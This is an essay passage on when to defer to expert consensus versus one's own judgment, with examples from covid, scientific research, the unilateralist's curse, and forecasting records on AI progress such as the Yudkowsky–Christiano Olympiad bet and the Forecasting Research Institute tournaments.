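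One of his examples was masks. He leaned slightly toward medical masks for the public but worried about cloth ones. In a trial with health workers, those wearing cloth masks had done worse than the control group, though many in the control group had worn medical masks. When someone brought up the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum years later, a commenter objected that the amateurs had basically been right about masks, and that people who trusted Lewis would have been more likely to catch the virus. A large trial that Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran in Bangladeshi villages partly supports both sides. Promoting surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by about 11 percent, but the trial couldn't establish that cloth masks helped.

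The authorities also made serious mistakes. The World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air, and people spent months washing their groceries. Some specialists in airborne particles had been right from early on, but a person who wanted to defer to the experts would have had to choose these specialists over the WHO's advisers, which is the problem Drexler raised about explosives. Some effective altruist offices made the same mistake as the WHO and put copper tape on surfaces to kill the virus.

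A day or two before the British government reversed its policy in March 2020, another commenter had said the policy was wrong. He rejected the comparison with a stopped clock, which is right only by chance. He had followed the news obsessively and estimated the fatality rate by comparing outbreaks in different countries, allowing for age and for how many cases each country's testing missed. He said none of this was especially difficult. But he admitted that, on little evidence, he had thought it fairly likely that the government's experts had misread the data from a cruise ship. He may have had good reasons for thinking the policy was wrong without knowing what mistake the experts had made.

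Lewis also joined this later discussion. He still defended modesty, but conceded that covid seemed at first sight to support his opponents. He guessed that effective altruists and rationalists had, on the whole, corrected their mistakes about transmission sooner than most of public health. He doubted that anyone could compare amateurs and experts fairly, because the result depends on which examples are chosen. The most perceptive amateur forecasters did far better than the worst government policies, but Singapore's response was better than the worst amateur advice.

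Another example in the same discussion was GiveWell, which two hedge fund employees with no background in foreign aid founded in 2007 to find the most cost-effective charities. Someone who judged by credentials in 2011 would have preferred Charity Navigator, an established evaluator whose chief executive had 30 years of experience with charities. A defender of deference replied that Charity Navigator didn't try to estimate cost-effectiveness, so GiveWell was filling a gap rather than overruling anyone. GiveWell's founders soon found that the work needed their full time, and they relied heavily on research by specialists in global health and development.

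## Believing a minority view and acting on it

Lewis advised the successful contrarian to bet on the experts while still looking for evidence against them. Consider a doctor in 1980 who suspects that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, when nearly all specialists blame acid and stress. She may find the evidence convincing and still conclude, because so many specialists disagree, that she is probably wrong. She can spend years testing the idea anyway. Whatever she believes, she also has to decide whether to give her patients antibiotics instead of the standard treatment. Finding a view persuasive, believing it all things considered, working on it and imposing it on other people are separate things, and a good reason for one may be a poor reason for another.

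### Which credence to report

Lewis shows why people should keep the first two separate by adding a third peer, Charlie, to the dispute about the oak. By their own lights, Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 0.4, so the average is 0.53. But suppose Beatrice talks to Adam first, moves to 0.6, and tells Charlie only that figure. Charlie averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4, and gets 0.6. He has counted Adam one and a half times, because half of Beatrice's new figure came from Adam.

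The error can spread. Suppose seven more people look at the tree, and each would say 0.4 judging only from what they see. If each averages that 0.4 with all the earlier reports and announces the result, as Charlie did, they will all announce 0.6. Nine of the ten people think, from what they can see, that the tree is probably not an oak, yet all ten say that it probably is. The average of their own impressions is 0.44.

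Lewis therefore advises people to report their credence by their own lights and use the all-things-considered figure for their own decisions. This is right when the listener will combine several reports, as Charlie will. Someone who can ask only Beatrice before deciding whether to cut down the tree would do better with her all-things-considered figure of 0.6. Beatrice can avoid the problem by giving both figures and saying which is which.

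### Sumner's two levels of belief

Lewis quotes Scott Sumner, one of the economics bloggers Yudkowsky relied on in judging the Bank of Japan. Sumner (2016) saw no objective reason to think his ideas were special just because they were his. In a follow-up on Econlib, he compared himself to a worker ant and said his job was to reach his own conclusions about the economy and argue for them, so that the profession could weigh them against everyone else's. But he thought that if he were made dictator, he should enact the consensus view of the best policy.

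A reader asked Sumner, an economics blogger, to imagine running the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, with the power to overrule all his colleagues. Something like the 2008 crisis is starting, his colleagues are about to repeat what he considers their mistake, and more than 90 percent of economists agree with them. Sumner said he would give way. He argued that if people knew one economics blogger would get the power to overrule the Fed, but not which one, they would think it a bad idea, and that learning he was the blogger shouldn't change his answer. He does want people to vote according to their own opinions, because an election combines all the voters' views.

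Sumner, in *You can't have it both ways*, applied this to his claim that central banks cancel out the effect of government spending on total demand. He accepted that the best forecast was that he was wrong, but he would keep arguing for the claim because repeating the consensus would make him no more useful than a textbook. A commenter objected that an ideal reasoner has one level of belief, which already takes other people's opinions into account. Sumner answered that combining the two levels would destroy useful information. The example of the oak supports him, since Charlie can't work out Beatrice's 0.4 if she tells him only 0.6. But this is a reason for her to report both numbers, which she could do while having only one belief.

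Another reader, Philo, discussed Sumner's example of a fund manager who thinks his own fund is the best but advises his mother to buy an index fund. Philo thought the advice showed what the manager believed, and that his faith in his own fund was only an inclination. Sumner denied that either level of belief ranked above the other and said the question of what he really believed had no answer. But he does rank them in his answer about the Fed, at least when he has to decide for other people.

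Someone can accept the consensus as the best forecast and still have reason not to enact it. Suppose Sumner gave his own view a 20 percent chance of being right, and his policy would cost $100 billion if he was wrong but save $1 trillion if he was right. On average it would gain $120 billion, so an epistemically modest dictator might adopt it. Sumner's rule therefore needs another justification, such as the danger that many economists would make the same calculation for their own policies and some would get it badly wrong.

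### Working on the less likely theory

If everyone just looked up the consensus, nobody would find the evidence that might change it. Lewis accepts this, and says modesty could be parasitic on people who investigate things for themselves. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how scientists should divide their work between rival theories. He imagined a case in which the evidence about burning began to favor a new theory at around noon on April 23, 1787. Before then, every rational chemist believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Soon afterward, they all followed Lavoisier, who explained burning by oxygen. The blog post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* explains that Kitcher thought each chemist would be right to believe the better-supported theory, but that the community shouldn't put all its effort into that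 theory.

For example, suppose ten laboratories are looking for a cure, and they all agree that approach A has a 70 percent chance of being right and approach B a 30 percent chance. Each laboratory working on the right approach has a 30 percent chance of finding the cure, independently of the others. If all ten work on A, the chance that at least one finds it is about 68 percent. If four switch to B, the chance rises to about 85 percent. The tenth laboratory on A adds very little, because the other nine would almost certainly find the cure if A were right.

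Ambition can produce much of this division without anyone believing that B is the better bet. When all ten laboratories work on A, each has about a 7 percent chance of making the discovery. The first laboratory to switch to B raises its chance to 9 percent. A second also gains slightly by switching, but a third would lose. With two laboratories on B, the chance of a cure is about 81 percent.

This works only if the laboratories know what the others are doing and can estimate each approach's chances. Michael Weisberg writes on the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* page that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of Kitcher's model, it behaved differently. They concluded that the model couldn't show that competition for credit produces the best division of work. In their own model, scientists explore an unknown landscape of possible approaches.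 Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson found errors in that model in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (2015), and argued that deliberately looking for novel approaches is not necessarily the best way to make discoveries.

The benefit in the ten-laboratory example comes from diminishing returns. If a cure required all ten laboratories to work together, sending four of them to B would guarantee failure. Whether a field gains from another dissenter, and how much, therefore depends on what that person could add to the main approach.

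### When researchers agree too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a related problem with computer simulations. His simulated researchers choose between two methods, see their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to, and revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Each then uses whichever method looks better. Zollman found that a group with fewer links between members could be more likely to settle on the better method.

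An example with three doctors shows how this can happen. They all know that the old treatment cures half of all patients and that the new one cures either 60 or 40 percent. The true figure, which they don't know, is 60. Ana starts out 60 percent confident that the new treatment is better, Ben 80 percent and Cleo 45 percent. Ana and Ben therefore each try it on ten patients, while Cleo stays with the old one. Ana cures only three, which happens about 5 percent of the time with a treatment this good. Ben cures five.

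Each cure multiplies by 1.5 (0.6/0.4) the odds that the new treatment is better, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Ana's three cures and seven failures divide the odds by about 5, and Ben's five cures and five failures leave them unchanged. If all three doctors see both sets of results, Ana's confidence that the new treatment is better drops to 23 percent, Ben's to 44 percent and Cleo's to 14 percent. They all go back to the old treatment, so they get no new results that could correct their mistake.

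Now suppose that Ana and Ben each talk only to Cleo. Ben doesn't hear about Ana's bad luck, so he stays at 80 percent and keeps using the new treatment. In each of the next three rounds he cures six patients out of ten, the average he should expect. Cleo sees this, rises to 65 percent and takes up the treatment too. After Cleo has had two average rounds, Ana is back at 60 percent and starts using it again.

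Limited communication makes a group more reliable, but a well-connected group usually learns faster when its early results are typical. Zollman also found that researchers with very firm initial opinions could prevent a group from giving up too soon. However, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he warned against combining firm opinions with limited communication, because people then disagree for too long and the group does worse than with either one alone.

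Zollman applied his model to the history of ulcers. Researchers had suggested a bacterial cause since the nineteenth century, but most gave up the idea after a 1954 study found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the early 1980s and won the Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. This history shows that a field can abandon a correct theory, but it doesn't establish that gastroenterologists did so because they communicated too well.

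Later work found that the effect is fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that fewer links helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, small samples and little difference between the methods. The doctors' example also depends on small samples. If Ana had treated 100 patients, the chance of curing 30 or fewer would have been less than one in a million. In *Robustness and idealizations in agent-based models of scientific interaction* (2020), Frey and Šešelja added features such as criticism between researchers and reluctance to switch theories, and found that the effect of communication then varied greatly with the conditions. Šešelja regards such simulations as showing how something could happen.

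The doctors also get stuck only because each always uses the treatment they think best. They could share everything and still find the better treatment if one doctor agreed to keep testing the new one. This is roughly what Lewis recommends, since that doctor would keep testing the treatment without having to believe it was better. Zollman's results give dissenters a reason to keep collecting evidence, but not to ignore other people's.

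### When one person can act for everybody

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits, but one person's misjudgment was enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that this problem arises whenever any one of several people can do something that affects everyone.

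In their model, each person estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Estimates are correct on average, but each contains an independent random error with a typical size of 1. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful. One person acting alone will wrongly think it is beneficial about 16 percent of the time. If five people could do it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 percent. With twenty people it is about 97 percent. They all mean well, but the most optimistic person decides for everybody. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because the other bidders all thought the item was worth less.

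The table applies the model to five people. It compares the harmful action with a beneficial one whose true value is +1.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful action happens | Chance that the beneficial action happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone acts if their estimate is above 0 | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Anyone acts if their estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| They hold a majority vote | 3% | 97% |

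Even leaving decisions to the tallest person prevents most of the harm, though Bostrom and colleagues don't seriously propose it. People who can't consult each other can instead demand a higher estimate before acting. They should ask what they would think of the action if they knew they were the most optimistic person in the group, since their choice makes a difference only in that case. Like averaging, these remedies work only if people make different mistakes.

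Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way is to let the group decide while keeping your own opinion, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". Sumner said he would do something close to this at the Fed, and the danger of acting alone gives him the further reason his rule needed. In 1974, a large group of biologists similarly agreed to stop certain experiments on recombining DNA until they could discuss the dangers together, and in February 1975 they met and agreed on guidelines. The same reasoning can also count against blocking a proposal alone. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so whether it is vetoed depends on the permanent member with the lowest opinion of it.

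The main objection comes from history. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the others with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit it isn't clear that following their principle would have improved history, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that people used to be so deferential that some rashness was a useful correction, and that this may be less true of scientists today.

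They add that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. He might have, but someone who can choose the voters can often choose the result. Lewis had the same difficulty in choosing a class of experts.

The same arithmetic that makes independent action dangerous also makes it useful for discovery. If twenty people each have a 5 percent chance of finding a cure, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will, and those who fail mostly lose their own time. In 1984 Marshall risked his own health by drinking a culture of the bacteria he suspected, to show that they could make a healthy person ill. A dissenter can therefore investigate and argue on much weaker grounds than would justify acting on other people's behalf. An exception is when the information itself is dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV, which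 soon becomes common knowledge because one of them mentions it at a conference.

### Working on a long shot

Lewis wonders whether most people could spend their lives on a theory they think is probably a dead end. He has noticed that geniuses often hold eccentric views, and accepts that people may need to be overconfident to do the best science. If so, he would still treat overconfidence as a drawback that the community should limit. Some people could explore strange ideas while others with better judgment decide how much to believe them.

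Yudkowsky didn't think modest people could do such work. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he considers people who think their view of some great danger has only a tiny chance of being sane, but work on the danger anyway because so much is at stake. The physicist Leo Szilard first saw that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If Szilard had really believed there was only a tiny chance that his idea mattered, Yudkowsky expects that he would have gone off to invent better refrigerators.

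In "Hero Licensing", Pat suggests that Yudkowsky might think his story is important enough to write even for a 0.0001 percent chance of success. Yudkowsky emphatically replies that he never says that. He thinks anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail, and that people who want to prevent a global catastrophe should be able to find something with a better chance of helping.

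Yudkowsky's main historical example involves a much larger probability. Szilard wanted the physicist Enrico Fermi to take chain reactions seriously, and Fermi said "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi called them a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fermi's figure was too low, because nothing in known physics made a chain reaction unlikely. He may be right, but Rabi's argument holds even at 10 percent. Fermi could have thought Szilard was probably wrong and still had an excellent reason to investigate.

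People often work on projects with odds like these. Researchers who test drugs in human trials know that most of the drugs will fail, though they also have salaries and other drugs to move on to, which a lone dissenter may not have. In the example of the ten laboratories, the less likely approach had a 30 percent chance of being right, so people could work on it without deluding themselves or counting on a miracle.

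Yudkowsky makes an exception for small contributions to a project that has a serious chance as a whole. For example, if 10,000 people contribute equally to a project with a 10 percent chance of success, each adds about 0.001 percentage points. Voting is similar. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* cites estimates that the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1/N and 10/N in an election with N voters, or at best one in a million with 10 million voters. Voting can still be worthwhile if a better government would benefit the whole population.

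Wilkinson (2020) goes further in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, arguing that a tiny chance of enough value can be better than a guaranteed modest amount, even when no larger project has a good chance of success. He says people who deny this have to turn down attractive trade-offs and either rank similar gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Yudkowsky objects that this sort of reasoning never works in real life. But someone who took a thousand separate 1 in 10,000 chances would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing none succeed, so failing every time would be little evidence that the gambles were bad.

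## The forecasting record on AI: individuals and panels

Lewis thought a track record would be the best way to settle the dispute over modesty. Some AI forecasts have now reached their deadlines, so people can begin to compare records. Most of these forecasts were about how fast AI would improve. Very few were about the difficulty of aligning it, which is the main reason for Yudkowsky's pessimism.

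### The Olympiad disagreement

In November 2021, Yudkowsky argued online with Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, who expected AI to advance more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. They looked for a near-term event on which their forecasts differed, and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would be capable of this by the end of 2025. Christiano at one point said less than 4 percent, but raised this to 8 percent after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal.

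Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could earn gold at it within the usual time limits. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky gave it 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the last of the six. They bet credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted both men equally would have reason to trust him twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won gold, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent, not much more than Yudkowsky's 84.

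In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools and no internet. Google also reached gold, though neither company's system solved the sixth problem. On the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had pointed out that "before the Olympiad" and "by the end of 2025" were different deadlines, but the market resolved to yes and he confirmed the result. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and that independent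 mathematicians checked the proof by computer.

Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought gold was unlikely. His Brier score was better than Christiano's, about 1.41 against 1.69, but both did far worse than a 50 percent forecast would have. One surprise doesn't show that either was badly calibrated, since events with a 16 percent chance do happen.

The result is also hard to count as a win for independent judgment over deference, because someone who wanted to defer to the experts could have ended up on either side. A commenter on Christiano's post believed most people working in deep learning would have given an even higher figure than 16 percent. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would have sided with him, and wished Yudkowsky had held the more contrarian view.

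Christiano had said in advance that if he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable very suddenly, from about 30 percent to 50, and his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from about 25 percent to 40. He would change these estimates somewhat less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. But he thought the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he would have preferred a larger set of bets.

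Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on. Yudkowsky named several things he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended, in which case he couldn't collect.

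### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate, then discussed their answers in teams. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

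The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.13 and 12 percent. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the various threats, both groups still gave AI the largest share, according to the institute and Rose Hadshar.

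Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and they were not a random sample. In the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader quoted its finding that 42 percent of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 percent of the superforecasters. Another noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. So deferring to these experts partly meant deferring to people from the movement in which Yudkowsky's arguments had spread.

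Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. If the participants had treated one another as peers, Lewis's rule would have brought their estimates together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were. This explanation fits the worried participants better than the superforecasters, who didn't change their estimates much either.

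The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it paid participants for predicting what the other participants would say. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. This pattern might be a sign of good judgment, but the institute and Hadshar warn that the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

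### Checking the short-term forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
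| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecast for the Olympiad was close to Christiano's. The superforecasters gave a gold medal about a seventh of the probability that Yudkowsky had, even though they had several more months of progress to look at.

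An earlier contest had a similar result. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that superforecasters, who have excellent records in geopolitics, underestimated progress by the widest margin. They kept doing so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. The best-calibrated forecasts were Steinhardt's own and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. One informed individual therefore did as well as a large crowd, and both did better than the superforecasters.

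Over all 38 questions in the tournament, however, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, but only AI changed quickly. If experts generally expect too much of their own subject, their success on AI may be partly luck.

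Typical participants were also less accurate than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical forecast, as Lewis would expect, but the institute found no evidence that it beat the trend line. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited the simple methods.

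### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute started a panel of 339 AI experts, who answer questions roughly once a month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute started the panel because policymakers often consult experts, but hardly anyone had systematically recorded what those experts expected.

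The Millennium Prize problems are a short list of famous mathematics problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. In August and September 2025, fourteen months before Alpöge's proof, the panel estimated when AI would solve one of them or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median probability as 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

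The panelists' explanations show how hard it was to choose whom to believe. Many who gave high probabilities cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said his company was close to solving one of the problems. One expert cited the president of the institute that awards the prize, who had said AI was very far from contributing anything serious. An outsider might well have preferred the institute's president, since he had no AI product to sell. Others gave low figures because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so they were forecasting a committee's timetable as well as the mathematics.

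The panel has since revised its views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. For example, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

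Even the revised forecasts may be too slow. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete with that reliability took a human expert about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. When Todd published his own forecasts in March 2025, many readers accused him of believing company hype, but he now thinks he was too cautious.

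Deferring to people with the best general forecasting records has so far worked badly for predicting the speed of AI progress, and deferring to AI experts has worked somewhat better. The company leaders had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but a listener who ignored them for that reason would have made worse forecasts.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

Nobody has a complete list of Yudkowsky's forecasts. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected some of them in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated extinction from AI as nearly certain. It contained few new arguments, so Garfinkel thought it alarmed people largely because of who had written it. He wanted them to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject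 for a long time.

Garfinkel considers two of the forecasts fairly clear misses. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010, and expected people to destroy the world with it unless superhuman AI came first. In 2001, he thought his own small team would build such an AI, probably by 2008 or 2010. His institute also sponsored a new programming language, Flare, whose documentation promised to solve problems no other language could realistically handle.

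Garfinkel calls his next three examples disputable. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using deep insights and little computing power to write an AI that could improve itself. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated knowledge, and his view fits later developments much better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, an AI project that Garfinkel now regards as a dead end. Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky's arguments of the early 2010s had gaps too large to justify his estimate at the time of about a 50 percent chance of doom, and that in 2016 Yudkowsky relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about advanced AI from a theorem about consistent preferences.

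The estimate of doom and the coherence arguments are not failed forecasts. A reader who finds Yudkowsky's arguments convincing won't count either as a mistake, and under Christensen's Independence principle, Garfinkel's rejection of those arguments can't be evidence that Yudkowsky is unreliable about them. The predictions about nanotechnology and Flare don't have this problem.

Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, but mainly because it ignored the difficulty of alignment.

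### Selection and relevance

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. In later reflections on the post, he explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and written down the examples that came to mind. He conceded that he had not properly defended his advice about how much to defer, and that he might drop the example of coherence arguments.

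Several misses chosen in this way are better evidence of how Yudkowsky goes wrong than of how often. All of them err toward drama and confidence, but a reader can't estimate his error rate from them. Someone in the discussion compared the nanotechnology forecast to a foolish high school essay. Garfinkel answered that hardly any twenty-year-olds conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organization to prevent it. He thought the forecast was especially relevant because Yudkowsky now says something so similar about AI.

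Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that cautious people have cleaner records because they have made few large claims. He added that Garfinkel's method favors people who report their all-things-considered credences over those who report their own independent judgments. If the community then defers to the cautious people, who are deferring to others, it will ignore the people who had the ideas. This is the double counting that Lewis illustrated with the oak tree, and it is a strong objection to ranking people by their public statements alone.

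Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for this and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of the ideas behind a project and other researchers are 10 percent sure. Ngo might halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45 percent, give it 30 percent of the weight, and arrive at about 20 percent overall, twice the other researchers' estimate.

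Another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, thought that people making decisions often need the actual probabilities. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50 percent, it matters in one case in two. Knowing which ideas to take seriously isn't enough for a donor choosing between the two causes.

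Lewis had counted AI as the one big win of Yudkowsky's circle. Garfinkel doesn't dispute this, and he credits Yudkowsky with getting many people to think about the danger. But he argues that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't always the best judge of whether it is true, since people can be early because they are more confident than the evidence allows. Yudkowsky's history fits this worry. He was working on superhuman AI in 2001 partly because he expected it within about ten years. Someone with a more accurate forecast might have felt no urgency and started later on a problem that did turn out to matter.

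### From the speed of AI to the difficulty of alignment

How much the Olympiad result should change your estimate of the danger depends on how much more you then trust the winner. If you trust two people equally, and one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90 percent and the other at 5, your own estimate would be 47.5 percent. If the pessimist then wins the Olympiad bet and you trust her twice as much as the other person on everything, your estimate rises to about 62 percent. A commenter on Christiano's post thought the winner deserved only about 1.05 times the loser's weight, given how little effort either man had put into the question. That would raise your estimate to about 48.5 percent. Christiano agreed that doubling the winner's weight would be unreasonable.

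The tournament gives some evidence on whether such credit carries over to views about long-term risks. The institute found almost no correlation between those views and participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions. This is a weak test for AI, because many of the 38 questions were about energy or weapons. As a group, the experts foresaw AI progress better than the superforecasters and were also more worried about AI, but many of them may have been worried before they entered the tournament.

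Faster AI progress increases the danger because it leaves less time for safety research. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labor cheaply arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. By their own estimates, superforecasters who now expect such AI sooner have reason to be several times more worried than they were. But even under that assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'. Most of the disagreement between the two groups was about what would happen once powerful AI existed, and the benchmark scores and the Olympiad provide little evidence about that.

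### What a fair comparison would need

Testing modesty itself would require forecasters to report both of Lewis's credences for each question. His advice implies that the all-things-considered credence will usually score better. Comparing Yudkowsky with a panel can't show this, because he is only one person, and people chose to examine his record after he became famous. A fair test would also include people who trusted their own judgment and concluded that AI was about to stall.

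It would need many questions as well. Suppose that, on questions like the Olympiad, one forecaster always says 16 percent, another always says 8, and 16 percent is right. The better forecaster gains one bit on the other when the event happens and loses about an eighth of a bit when it doesn't, for an average gain of about 0.05 bits per question. It would take about 87 independent questions before an observer could expect odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the better forecaster. Questions about AI are seldom independent. One advance in language models can raise scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading, so the four AI results in the tournament provide less evidence than four independent results would.

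The wording of the question matters too. The institute asked its 2025 panel what share of its members would describe progress by the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. Expecting 30 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" is different from thinking that rapid progress has a 30 percent chance. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows that the institute revised its report after readers pointed out the confusion.

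*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would soon show who is good at predicting capabilities. Finding out who is right about alignment would also require questions such as whether a particular method of detecting deception will still work on models much more capable than today's. Forecasters would have to agree beforehand on what counts as working.

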